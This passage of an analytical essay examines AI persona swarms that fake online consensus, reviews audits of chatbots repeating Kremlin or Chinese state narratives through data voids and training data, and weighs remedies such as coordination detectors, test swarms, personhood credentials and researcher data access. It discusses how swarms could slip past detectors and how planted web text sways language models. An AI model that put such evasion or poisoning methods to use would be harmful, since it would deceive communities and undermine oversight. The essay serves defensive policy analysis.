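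*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports much lower rates. The researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots, repeating them from two countries to collect 416 answers. Five per cent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 per cent linked to a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The links appeared almost entirely in answers to very specific questions that reputable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers blame these gaps, known as data voids, rather than grooming. They also criticise NewsGuard for not distinguishing answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

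Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a far larger test, with 6,000 questions, five leading models and nearly 90,000 answers. When the questions were about stories the Kremlin was pushing, less than 10 per cent of the answers agreed with the Kremlin. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

Models do worse when researchers deliberately look for data voids. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the monitoring group Global Disinformation Index asked two models about claims that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered. Both models repeated the claims in about 70 per cent of their answers, counting answers that also cast doubt on the claim. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in about a third of all its answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 in about a fifth.

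A study by the think tank Demos falls in between. It found that about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, while 52 per cent rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

These results are compatible if planted text matters mainly on topics nobody else has written about. One page may be enough there, so the operator doesn't need to fake agreement. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it hadn't. Claude repeated the Russian defence ministry's claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. Yousif's participants also took the shared source into account when four articles about a bear all quoted one witness.

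Most of these audits reveal little about training, however, because a chatbot that searches the web can find a page that was never in its training data. GDI's results concern searches of that kind. Better evidence that web text can change the model itself comes from propaganda that governments publish through their own media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, examined a public collection of Chinese web text that developers use for training. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

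Waight and colleagues then trained a small model further on 6,400 scripted articles. When they questioned it in Chinese about China's government, its answers were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on scripted news answered no and referred to a "people's democracy".

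The Chinese state influenced AI models without using invented people. Waight and colleagues think that this influence has so far been unintentional, but that governments now have a reason to seek it. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, which means much of the text had already lost its visible connection to the state.

### When people stop believing the crowd

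General distrust can spread even when no deception succeeds. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to lose trust in platforms, and in one another, once they realise how much of what they read may be artificial. Some will retreat to private groups or fall silent. Users will mistake real people for bots, and others will call opponents bots to discredit them. An operator might even be glad to get caught, since news of the manipulation also causes confusion. Platforms lose money when users leave, so they have a reason to step in, but they will probably manage the problem rather than end it.

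Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of the 22 authors, says in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* that lower trust in unknown voices could empower celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to break through. In a mayoral race, this would help a well-known candidate against a newcomer. Schroeder and colleagues accept that the change might be an improvement if people turned to careful journalists instead.

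This is a problem for the argument about synthetic consensus, because a faked majority persuades only people who think it may be real, and it persuades them less as they come to distrust what they see. The example of the ten commenters who accused the council's contractor of overcharging shows that even a little suspicion is enough to make a faked majority less persuasive.

In that example, a reader first thought the accusation was 20 per cent likely, and ten independent comments raised her estimate to 93.5 per cent. She never considered that somebody might have staged them. Suppose she now thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they were staged, and assumes that an operator would post the same ten comments whether or not the accusation was true.

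The answer also depends on how often real commenters agree. Let each of them make the accusation 60 per cent of the time if it is true and 40 per cent of the time if it is false, and otherwise defend the contractor. This keeps each comment 1.5 times as likely if the accusation is true. Now imagine 10,000 accusations of this kind, of which 2,000 are true:

- Operators stage 1 per cent of the discussions. That produces ten accusing comments in 20 cases where the accusation is true and 80 where it is false.
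- In the other 1,980 cases where it is true, ten real commenters all agree about 12 times, because 0.6 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.006.
- In the other 7,920 cases where it is false, they all make the accusation about once.

The reader therefore sees ten unanimous accusers in 113 cases, and they are right in 32 of them, or 28 per cent. Ten real people so rarely agree on a disputed question that unanimous comments are more likely to be staged, even if staging was unlikely to begin with. The reader gave staging a 1 per cent chance before reading the ten comments, and should give it about 89 per cent afterwards.

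The table shows the probability she should give the accusation as the number of unanimous comments grows, assuming that every comment in a staged discussion is fake.

| Unanimous comments | If she never suspects staging | If she gives staging a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 36% | 35% |
| 5 | 65% | 52% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 28% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 20% |

If a reader suspects that the agreement may be faked, each agreeing comment makes her more likely to believe the accusers up to the fifth, and less likely after that. By the twentieth, her belief is back to where it was before she read any comments.

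The effect is much smaller when agreement is unsurprising. If 90 per cent of commenters would make a true accusation and 60 per cent a false one, each comment is still 1.5 times as likely if the accusation is true. But ten real people would agree fairly often in this case, so the suspicious reader should still be 85 per cent confident that the accusation is true. The damage is therefore greatest on questions that normally divide people, as many political questions do.

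If operators staged only unanimous discussions, a little dissent would also help the reader. Nine accusations and one denial would bring the reader to about 86 per cent. But an operator who understood this would invent a dissenter. The mother in the swimming pool story was already partly a dissenter, because she was sad about the sale but mentioned the mould.

Suppose there is no operator, and the contractor really has overcharged ten residents who don't know one another. All ten complain, but the suspicious reader's confidence that he overcharges rises only to 28 per cent. Real agreement has lost most of its value to her as evidence. Deleting fake accounts won't restore that value, because her suspicion comes from her belief that agreement is sometimes faked, not from any particular account. The harm to the way a community processes information can therefore continue after the deception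 has ended and the operators have gone.

This helps the contractor, who can call the ten residents bots. Writers on AI use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage of being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. In 2024 a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris must be fake because the side of her plane didn't reflect the crowd. Thousands of people had been there, and the plane was angled away from them, as the Atlantic Council (2024) explains. Kunst has suggested that large street protests could expose a swarm, but most people would see the protests only in pictures.

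A faked majority can still affect people who distrust it. *Authoritarian Propaganda* (Huang and Chen, 2026) reviews research showing that propaganda can have political effects without persuading the public. The review is about authoritarian governments, but something similar could happen in Helen Marsh's town. A supporter who sees through the personas might still keep quiet if she thinks they have fooled her neighbours.

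### Do people discount unanimity?

Most people probably don't reason like the suspicious reader, who has to imagine a hidden operator and then work out how rarely ten honest people would agree. Yousif's participants often failed to give less weight to agreement even when it openly came from a shared source, which is a simpler adjustment.

Some of Lee and Lee's participants and many of Asch's students suspected that the voices around them weren't independent. But none of these experiments varied how strongly people suspected that the agreement was staged, so none directly tests whether people discount agreement they think may be staged.

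People could do the same damage without calculating probabilities. A reader who stops taking comments seriously keeps her estimate at 20 per cent whatever she reads, even when the complaints are real.

People might also be suspicious only when it suits them. Simon and Altay point out that group identity and motivated reasoning, the habit of favouring conclusions one already likes, make people more receptive to misinformation. If these also influence whom people suspect, Marsh's supporters would dismiss her critics as bots, her opponents would dismiss her defenders, and each side would still believe the accounts that agreed with it. A swarm could then deceive some people while making others distrustful, so the two harms would no longer limit each other much. This is the most worrying outcome, but it remains a conjecture.

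### How much does faked agreement matter?

Schroeder and colleagues largely accept pixelraider's complaint that social media never reflected public opinion. They write that they are starting from a public sphere strained by decades of technological disruption and democratic decline, not an idealised one. That makes their claim more believable but also more modest. Swarms would make a poor source of information worse, whereas Marcus and colleagues subtitled their essay "When AI Can Fake Majorities, Democracy Slips Away". Some distrust might even be healthy, since a reader who was 93.5 per cent sure of an accusation because ten strangers had made it was arguably too trusting.

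A second objection is that politicians and the mass media matter far more. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that AI's influence on the elections of 2023 and 2024 was minor compared with politicians' willingness to lie and break other norms. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a similar conclusion under the title *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*.

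Schroeder and colleagues also concede much of this, calling domestic political elites major drivers of disinformation. But politicians can hire a swarm or quote one. If Marsh's rival announces that the town has turned against her, he can cite the 400 personas as evidence. Voters can discount his own lies more easily because they know who is speaking, but that doesn't make the swarm more influential, since a party leader on the evening news reaches people who never open the town's online groups.

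Simon and Altay argue mainly that mass persuasion is hard, whatever the tool. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections. Yet a review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections, and nine new experiments found the same. An eight-month online campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters changed turnout only slightly. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

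A message also has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. Simon and Altay argue that the internet already holds more misinformation than people want, so producing more of it changes little. They quote a review by Budak and colleagues, which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and concentrated among "a narrow fringe" of people who seek it out.

This is strong evidence about advertisements and falsehoods, but synthetic consensus is neither. Unlike advertisements, a swarm's accounts can pose as neighbours, and they can reach people who never sought them out by joining the group where those people ask about roadworks. Simon and Altay write that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy, but a swarm can try to do so through months of friendly chat. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, an agent who was won over had more influence on people it had chatted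 with first. Simon and Altay also allow that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates, which is often true of local disputes.

Still, these replies show only that the evidence doesn't rule out the danger. People's loyalties and experience would protect them from a fake majority just as they do from an advertisement, and better AI models won't change that.

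The last objection is that if distrust is harmful, warnings about swarms can do harm too. Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI and elections could reduce people's trust in democracy and their satisfaction with it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* cites research suggesting that panic about disinformation can make people doubt credible news and support repressive policies. The researchers add that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, so an alarmed report can give propagandists what they want. If a headline leads the reader to think there is a 1 per cent chance that the agreement of ten honest residents was staged, she loses as much confidence in them as she would if a real swarm had raised the same suspicion.

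The headline's warning does her more good than harm only if staging is common enough. If operators stage 1 per cent of discussions, a reader who never suspects staging will be 93.5 per cent sure of the accusation in all 113 unanimous cases and wrong in 81 of them. If they stage none, the accusers will be right in 12 of the 13 unanimous cases, and the warning will make her doubt every accusation. If wrongly believing an accusation is as bad as wrongly doubting one, the warning does more good than harm when operators stage more than about one discussion in 500. Nobody knows the real rate, since investigators would probably miss a competent operator.

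## Which remedies fit a harm of this kind?

A remedy for synthetic consensus has to show who is speaking independently, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether Helen Marsh would make a good mayor. Fact-checking the claims made about her would leave her 400 invented critics in place.

Schroeder and colleagues want to police coordination partly because this avoids setting up a central arbiter of truth. If a platform deletes false posts, somebody has to settle disputes about wars, vaccines and budgets, and whoever gets that job can use it to silence opponents. Deleting 400 accounts for hiding a common operator doesn't require anyone to decide whether their posts are true. The researchers object to putting one authority in charge of judging truth, though they say professional fact-checkers have been remarkably accurate.

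But someone still has to decide which kinds of coordination are deceptive, and that decision can be just as political. In 2018 Facebook aimed its rules at groups that work together to "mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". According to research that Kunst and colleagues cite, the company has since narrowed its definition to "adversarial threat actors", which leaves much highly coordinated activity alone. Governments can also retaliate. When Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for deceptive coordination during Uganda's 2021 election, the authorities blocked Facebook, as Schroeder and colleagues recount in their October paper.

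### Watching for improbable coordination

Marcus and colleagues object that platforms wait until a campaign has spread and then delete thousands of accounts at once. In Marsh's case the deletions came too late, because real residents were already repeating the complaint about missed meetings. The essay's first proposal is continuous monitoring, which would catch the personas before they change what the town appears to think (premise 4).

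Because AI can word every post differently, the monitor would look at how accounts behave over time. In the swimming pool story, personas in several groups drop the argument about taxes and take up mould within a day. If 5 per cent of residents change their main argument on an ordinary day, and ten particular accounts act independently, the chance that all ten change on a given day is about one in ten trillion. But this calculation assumes that nothing innocent connects the accounts. If the local paper has just printed photographs of the mould, ten real residents might easily switch together.

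Newer detectors combine several such clues. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that flag accounts which post at the same times and share habits of AI-written language. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites an experiment in which detectors trained on traditional bots lost accuracy against a simulated botnet run by language models. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that coordinated AI agents are fundamentally hard to detect, because they resemble people, persist, fit their surroundings and can change their behaviour on request. Schroeder and colleagues also expect attackers to adapt. They aim to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered, but don't promise to stop it.

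Even an accurate detector can flag more real people than fake accounts when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10,000 are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes while wrongly flagging only 2 per cent of real people. It flags 9,000 fakes and 19,800 of the 990,000 real people, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to real people.

For nine-tenths of the list to be fake, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Or the platform could run a second, equally accurate check on everyone the first one flagged. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, that would leave 8,100 fakes and only 396 real people. But their mistakes would probably overlap, because whatever causes one detector to flag real people as a swarm is likely to cause another to do the same.

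Detecting swarms by timing, account age and content can wrongly flag genuine campaigners. The secretary of the swimming club might email 200 members, ask them to write something that evening, and suggest three points. The members would post within two hours and make the same points, and many would have joined the town's online group that week. By those measures, they would look more like a swarm than the consultant's thirty personas, who arrived in the spring and have been chatting about roadworks ever since. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) treats the distinction between deliberate coordination and behaviour that emerges from a crowd as essential to understanding influence online. Schroeder and colleagues accept that real movements often come in bursts and that a swarm could learn to imitate them.

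The harm from a false alarm depends on what the platform does next. Deleting every account on the list would silence 19,800 people. Asking the account holders to show that they are real would only annoy most of them. A human reviewer could also look at the largest clusters first. The *Science* article proposes that companies promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and have a process for dealing with mistakes.

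Platforms also have a reason not to look hard for fake accounts, since these inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want legal mandates and public audits, backed by the threat of removal from app stores or advertising markets. They recognise that a government could use such mandates to punish the platforms it dislikes.

The closest existing law is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest rules cover services that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. These companies must assess the risks their services pose, including risks to elections, and pay for outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*,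 found this year's reports so long and legalistic that their outlet built an AI tool to search them. An annual self-assessment falls far short of a live detector that the public can audit. Smaller platforms have fewer duties, so most of the rules would not apply to a town's independent web forum.

### Practising on simulated swarms

The essay's second proposal is for researchers to fill an imitation social network with AI agents, release a test swarm into it, and see which safeguards fail. This could improve the detectors that interrupt a step in the harm the essay describes, but it wouldn't interrupt any step by itself.

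Its great advantage is that the researchers know which accounts are fake. Nobody knows this on a live platform, where undetected personas count as people, so nobody can measure figures like the 90 per cent and 2 per cent in the example above.

Researchers have started building these test networks. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) presents a simulated platform, run with up to 100,000 agents, that records who tried to influence whom, what each agent saw, and how the agents' beliefs changed. TeleTwin simulates discussion on Telegram during a crisis and is designed to test how much coordination a detector can still find after a campaign has paraphrased and translated its messages.

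The beliefs in IO Factory are variables that the researcher configured, so changes in them can't show that a real audience would change its mind. These simulations should therefore be more useful for testing detectors than for predicting elections. Even then, a detector may learn to recognise the test swarm and miss one built differently. A simulator that shows defenders where a safeguard is weak would show an attacker the same thing, so its makers have to think about who gets access.

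### Proving that an account belongs to a person

The essay's third proposal addresses premise 2, the assumption that separate accounts are separate people. If a platform could guarantee this, residents who counted accounts would at least be counting people. Marcus and colleagues suggest a digital stamp that shows its holder is a unique human without revealing who, and would require it for "high-reach interactions".

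Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, explain how such a stamp could work. They set two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace what the holder does with it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. For a resident of Marsh's town, the process might go like this:

1. She proves to an issuer that she is a person it hasn't served before. The issuer might be a government office that checks her tax number, or an organisation that asks her to appear in person.
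2. The issuer puts a credential on her phone.
3. When she joins the town's online group, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of cryptography that shows a statement is true (here, "I hold a valid credential") and reveals nothing else.
4. The group also receives a pseudonym that her credential always produces for that site. If she tries to open a second account there, the same pseudonym turns up and the site can refuse.
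5. On a dating site her credential produces a different pseudonym, so the two sites can't tell that they have the same user.

The design relies on AI being unable to pass for a human in person or break modern cryptography. It also stops people from returning to a site under a new name after the site suspends their account.

The credential doesn't show who writes the posts. Adler and colleagues admit that its holder could hand the account to an AI agent, but the agent would still appear as only one person. This gap would be serious for ordinary spam or lies, but it matters much less for synthetic consensus, where the harm comes from how many people appear to agree.

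This works less well against small campaigns, so it would give the least protection to small communities, which looked most exposed earlier. Marcus and colleagues say that it would be "financially ruinous" to run ten thousand accounts in secret, but operators could still buy or steal other people's credentials. If borrowing one cost $20, ten thousand would cost $200,000, which might deter a scammer but would hardly deter a government. The 400 personas against Marsh would cost $8,000, and the thirty in the swimming pool story $600, a trivial sum to a developer who wants the site. Those thirty might not need credentials at all, since a persona chatting to a few hundred neighbours may not count as a high-reach account.

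Having several issuers would also weaken the limit on accounts per person, because a site that accepted five issuers might have to allow each person five accounts. Adler and colleagues favour having more than one so that people can choose whom to trust.

The more serious risks fall on people who can't get a credential or don't dare to. About 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. If readers come to treat unverified accounts as probable bots, these people will lose their audience even on sites that still let them post. Dissidents also risk retaliation. The October paper cites evidence that opponents of the Egyptian government tried to reduce this risk by using accounts without personal details and deleting posts that called for protests. The mathematics behind a credential may keep its holder from being traced, but dissidents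 have to trust that it does, and other kinds of online tracking can still identify them.

Adler and colleagues warn that governments might deny credentials to their critics, and that an issuer might create fraudulent ones for its own use. A hostile government that did both would run a swarm of fake accounts certified as real people, while its real opponents looked like bots. It therefore matters who issues the credentials, who audits them, and whether a site accepts credentials from outside the country. Schroeder and colleagues call for optional systems, verified pseudonyms and strong legal protection against unmasking. The *Science* article suggests small subscription fees and periodic rechecks to catch hijacked accounts.

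Some of this technology is already in use, though mostly for commerce. World, a project that verifies people with biometrics, raised $52 million in July 2026 to expand its credential on services such as Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In September it released free software for zero-knowledge identity proofs (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). A month later it launched tools for banks and for people who use AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). World raised its money by selling cryptocurrency tokens, which Adler and colleagues caution can complicate the relationship between issuers and holders. They also mention a public alternative, the Person Credential issued by the Canadian province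 of British Columbia.

European regulators have not ruled on proof of human, but they have addressed age checks, a similar measure. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board tells platforms to avoid age checks that allow "unambiguous online identification" of users. By the same reasoning, an anonymous credential should be far easier to defend in Europe than requiring everyone to upload a passport.

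### Letting researchers see the data

Outsiders can't check whether Marsh's critics share an operator unless they can see how the accounts behave. Marcus and colleagues want the law to guarantee vetted researchers free access to platform data, with protection for users' privacy. Access lets people outside the platform discover that premise 2 is false in a particular case, though it doesn't stop a swarm.

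Researchers have less data now than they did a few years ago. X ended free academic access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts these changes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* and argues for new access rights in Britain. Schroeder also warns in Forskning.no's *Advarer mot påvirkning fra ondsinnede KI-svermer* (2026) that the lack of insight into platforms has become a threat.

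The EU has gone furthest in law. Since 2023, Article 40 of the DSA has given researchers a right to publicly available data from the largest platforms. The Commission adopted the procedure for requesting non-public data in July 2025, and a portal for requests opened that October. But Kunst and colleagues report that platforms have delayed or refused requests even for public data. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarises a conference talk that called Article 40 helpful but imperfect.

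One reason is that the DSA never defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this by offering only predefined, anonymised totals. These totals are nearly useless for detecting synthetic consensus. They might show that 640 of 1,000 accounts oppose Marsh, which is the false impression the consultant wanted to create. To find the 400 personas, a researcher would need to know when each account posted, which others it interacted with and how its arguments changed. Kunst and colleagues point out that the EU's rules don't explicitly cover timing patterns, maps of connections between accounts or clusters of similar posts. Researchers must also justify each request as necessary, which is difficult when they don't know what the platform holds. The proposed solution is a minimum list of data that platforms must provide, which would need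 no new law.

The same records could endanger activists who coordinate in private, because a map that exposes a consultant's personas also exposes the activists' network, so the vetting has to work. Access that takes a year to arrive comes too late to protect an election, although researchers can still use it to explain what happened. In the United States, researchers have no equivalent legal right and depend on agreements that companies can withdraw.

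### An observatory without a Ministry of Truth

The essay's fifth proposal is an AI Influence Observatory, a network of academic groups and charities that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of swarms. It would identify who was behind the accounts without judging their arguments. In Marsh's case, it might report that one consultant ran 400 of the 640 accounts that opposed her. Knowing this might stop residents from going along with those accounts (premise 5).

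Such a report is also less likely than a general warning to make people distrust everyone, because a resident who is told which 400 accounts were fake can ignore those and keep listening to the rest. The observatory could do even more good by investigating a crowd that looks suspicious, such as the swimming club's 200 members, and reporting that it found no common operator. Neither the essay nor the article mentions this use, perhaps because proving independence is much harder than proving a connection.

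Marcus and colleagues insist that the observatory "cannot be a government-run 'Ministry of Truth'". The *Science* article, which two of them led, is less strict. It would include multilateral institutions, and its closing paragraph raises the possibility of governments launching the observatory. A government can start an institution without running it, but a government that funds the observatory could still discourage reports about its own party. This case matters most because the article names domestic politicians as frequent sources of manipulation. The label of independent verification can also be abused. According to the October paper, Ethiopia's government has adopted the language of fact-checking for its own communications.

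Europe already has a similar network, the European Digital Media Observatory, whose regional hubs check facts and teach media literacy. In the summer of 2026, one hub surveyed 14 of the national regulators that enforce the DSA (MedDMO, *DSA implementation in practice*, 2026). The hubs could take on reports about coordination, but much of their current work is judging content, and they would need the data access described above. For Africa, Schroeder and colleagues propose early-warning networks built on regional bodies such as the African Union, which already coordinate election observation.

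### Labels, defensive agents and money

The *Science* article proposes three remedies that the essay leaves out. One is an optional "AI shield", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm, with a short note explaining why, and let users hide them or move them down their feeds. The scoring of posts could run on the user's own device. Readers would see from the label that the posts may not come from separate people.

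But more than two-thirds of the accounts labelled by the detector in the earlier example would belong to real people. Schroeder and colleagues also foresee swarms filing false reports to get their opponents labelled. And a label may not cancel the effect of a crowd. On one topic in Song and colleagues' experiment, three chatbots swayed people more than a single chatbot did, although nobody thought they were human.

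Under the EU's AI Act, developers must mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form, and organisations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it unless a person has reviewed it. But a reader who knows that AI wrote four hundred posts still can't tell whether they came from one operator or four hundred separate people.

A second proposal is to counter a swarm with openly labelled AI agents that post accurate information where someone has verified manipulation. The authors call this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use the agents to promote itself or drown out critics. They would allow it only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign.

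In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter sharply reduced conformity, but that dissenter appeared to be another student. The result may not apply to a defensive agent labelled as a machine, which can't pass as a neighbour who disagrees. The agent could tell residents what the observatory had found, or quote a survey, but a notice at the top of the group could do the same without adding more artificial voices to the discussion.

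The remaining idea is to make fake engagement less profitable. Platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms spread, ignore artificial likes when they rank posts, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. Governments would act against the firms that sell fake followers and influence campaigns. Ignoring artificial likes would mean fewer people see the personas (premise 4), and a smaller market would make them more expensive to run (premise 3).

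These measures should work best against operators who want money, such as the cryptocurrency promoters behind fox8. They should work less well against the developer who wants the swimming pool or a foreign intelligence service, because neither needs advertising revenue. Platforms also need better detection first, since they can't discount artificial engagement until they identify it. The authors want the rules to cover parties, campaigns and officeholders, and they expect resistance from politicians who benefit from these services.

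### When real people post the messages

All these remedies need to be assessed differently when the accounts are genuine, as they are in cyborg propaganda. Tools for running such campaigns are already on sale. Kunst and colleagues describe one, LogiVote, a platform that writes a unique comment for each user and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

Is agreement synthetic if people really hold the opinion but an app prompts them to post it? Suppose Marsh's rival uses such an app instead of personas. The app prompts 150 residents who really oppose Marsh, and who would otherwise have stayed quiet, to post a caption about the missed meetings. They join the 240 already posting against her, so she has 390 critics and 360 supporters, and her apparent support falls from 60 per cent to 48.

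A neighbour who wants to know how many people oppose Marsh has learned something true, because all 390 are real and sincere. She may still misjudge the balance of opinion, since Marsh's quiet supporters have no app, but a telephone campaign could have the same effect, and few people would call that fraud. She would make a bigger mistake if she thought that 150 people had each looked at Marsh's record and decided that the meetings mattered, because one organiser made that decision. The posts give a mostly honest count of opinions, but they provide little more evidence about Marsh than a single post would.

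This isn't synthetic consensus by the strict definition, because no single operator controls the accounts and any member can refuse to post. It gets closer as members think less for themselves, and it is hard to tell apart from a swarm if they post for money without reading the caption. Kunst and colleagues set four conditions under which such an app could fairly claim to empower people. Poor groups must be able to use it on much the same terms as rich ones. Members must be able to see who directs and funds the messages. They must also be able to rewrite the messages substantially. The organiser must be identifiable and follow the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. They conclude that the commercial products fail all four. However, some of their evidence comes from the companies' promotional material, which shows what a product is for but is little evidence of how carefully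 its users read.

Most of the remedies lose much of their force here:

| Remedy | What happens when the accounts belong to real supporters |
|---|---|
| Monitoring for coordination | May notice the pattern, but can't easily tell it from the swimming club's email |
| Proof of human | Every account passes, and the badge makes the posts more convincing |
| Researcher access | Can reveal shared timing and themes, though not necessarily who sent the instructions |
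| Observatory | Can name the organiser if somebody finds the app |
| Labels on suspicious posts | Would stigmatise citizens for saying what they believe |
| Disclosure by the organiser | Reveals the common source and leaves people free to post |

Strict proof-of-human requirements could even encourage operators to recruit or pay real people, because invented ones would become more expensive. Kunst and colleagues argue that technical tests for whether a person or an AI wrote a message would be a poor answer, because they would penalise people who use AI to write in a second language or to cope with a disability.

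They prefer to regulate the organiser, who has to advertise the app and recruit members, and so is much easier to find than a covert botnet. Their main proposal would require some apps to register in the same way as an American political action committee, a body that spends money on elections and reports where it came from. An app would have to register if it wrote or selected what users post, directed their timing and targets from the centre, and received payment from a political actor. Members could still post whatever they liked. But a party that built its own app, or a rich volunteer who ran one for free, might not meet the payment condition and so avoid registering.

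No such registration rule is in force. Kunst and colleagues think American states could act first, because the national election regulator is deadlocked and requiring disclosure raises fewer free-speech problems than restricting content. In the EU, a regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, does part of what such a rule would do. Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, provides no way to deal with an organised campaign by verified people.

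Random-sample polling, a much older tool, works equally well against personas and apps. A pollster who questions 400 randomly chosen residents can estimate Marsh's support to within about five percentage points, whoever has been posting about her. The essay's five proposals don't include polling. The pollster would have to draw the sample from the electoral roll or a list of addresses, since personas could answer an open web survey, and somebody would have to pay for the poll.
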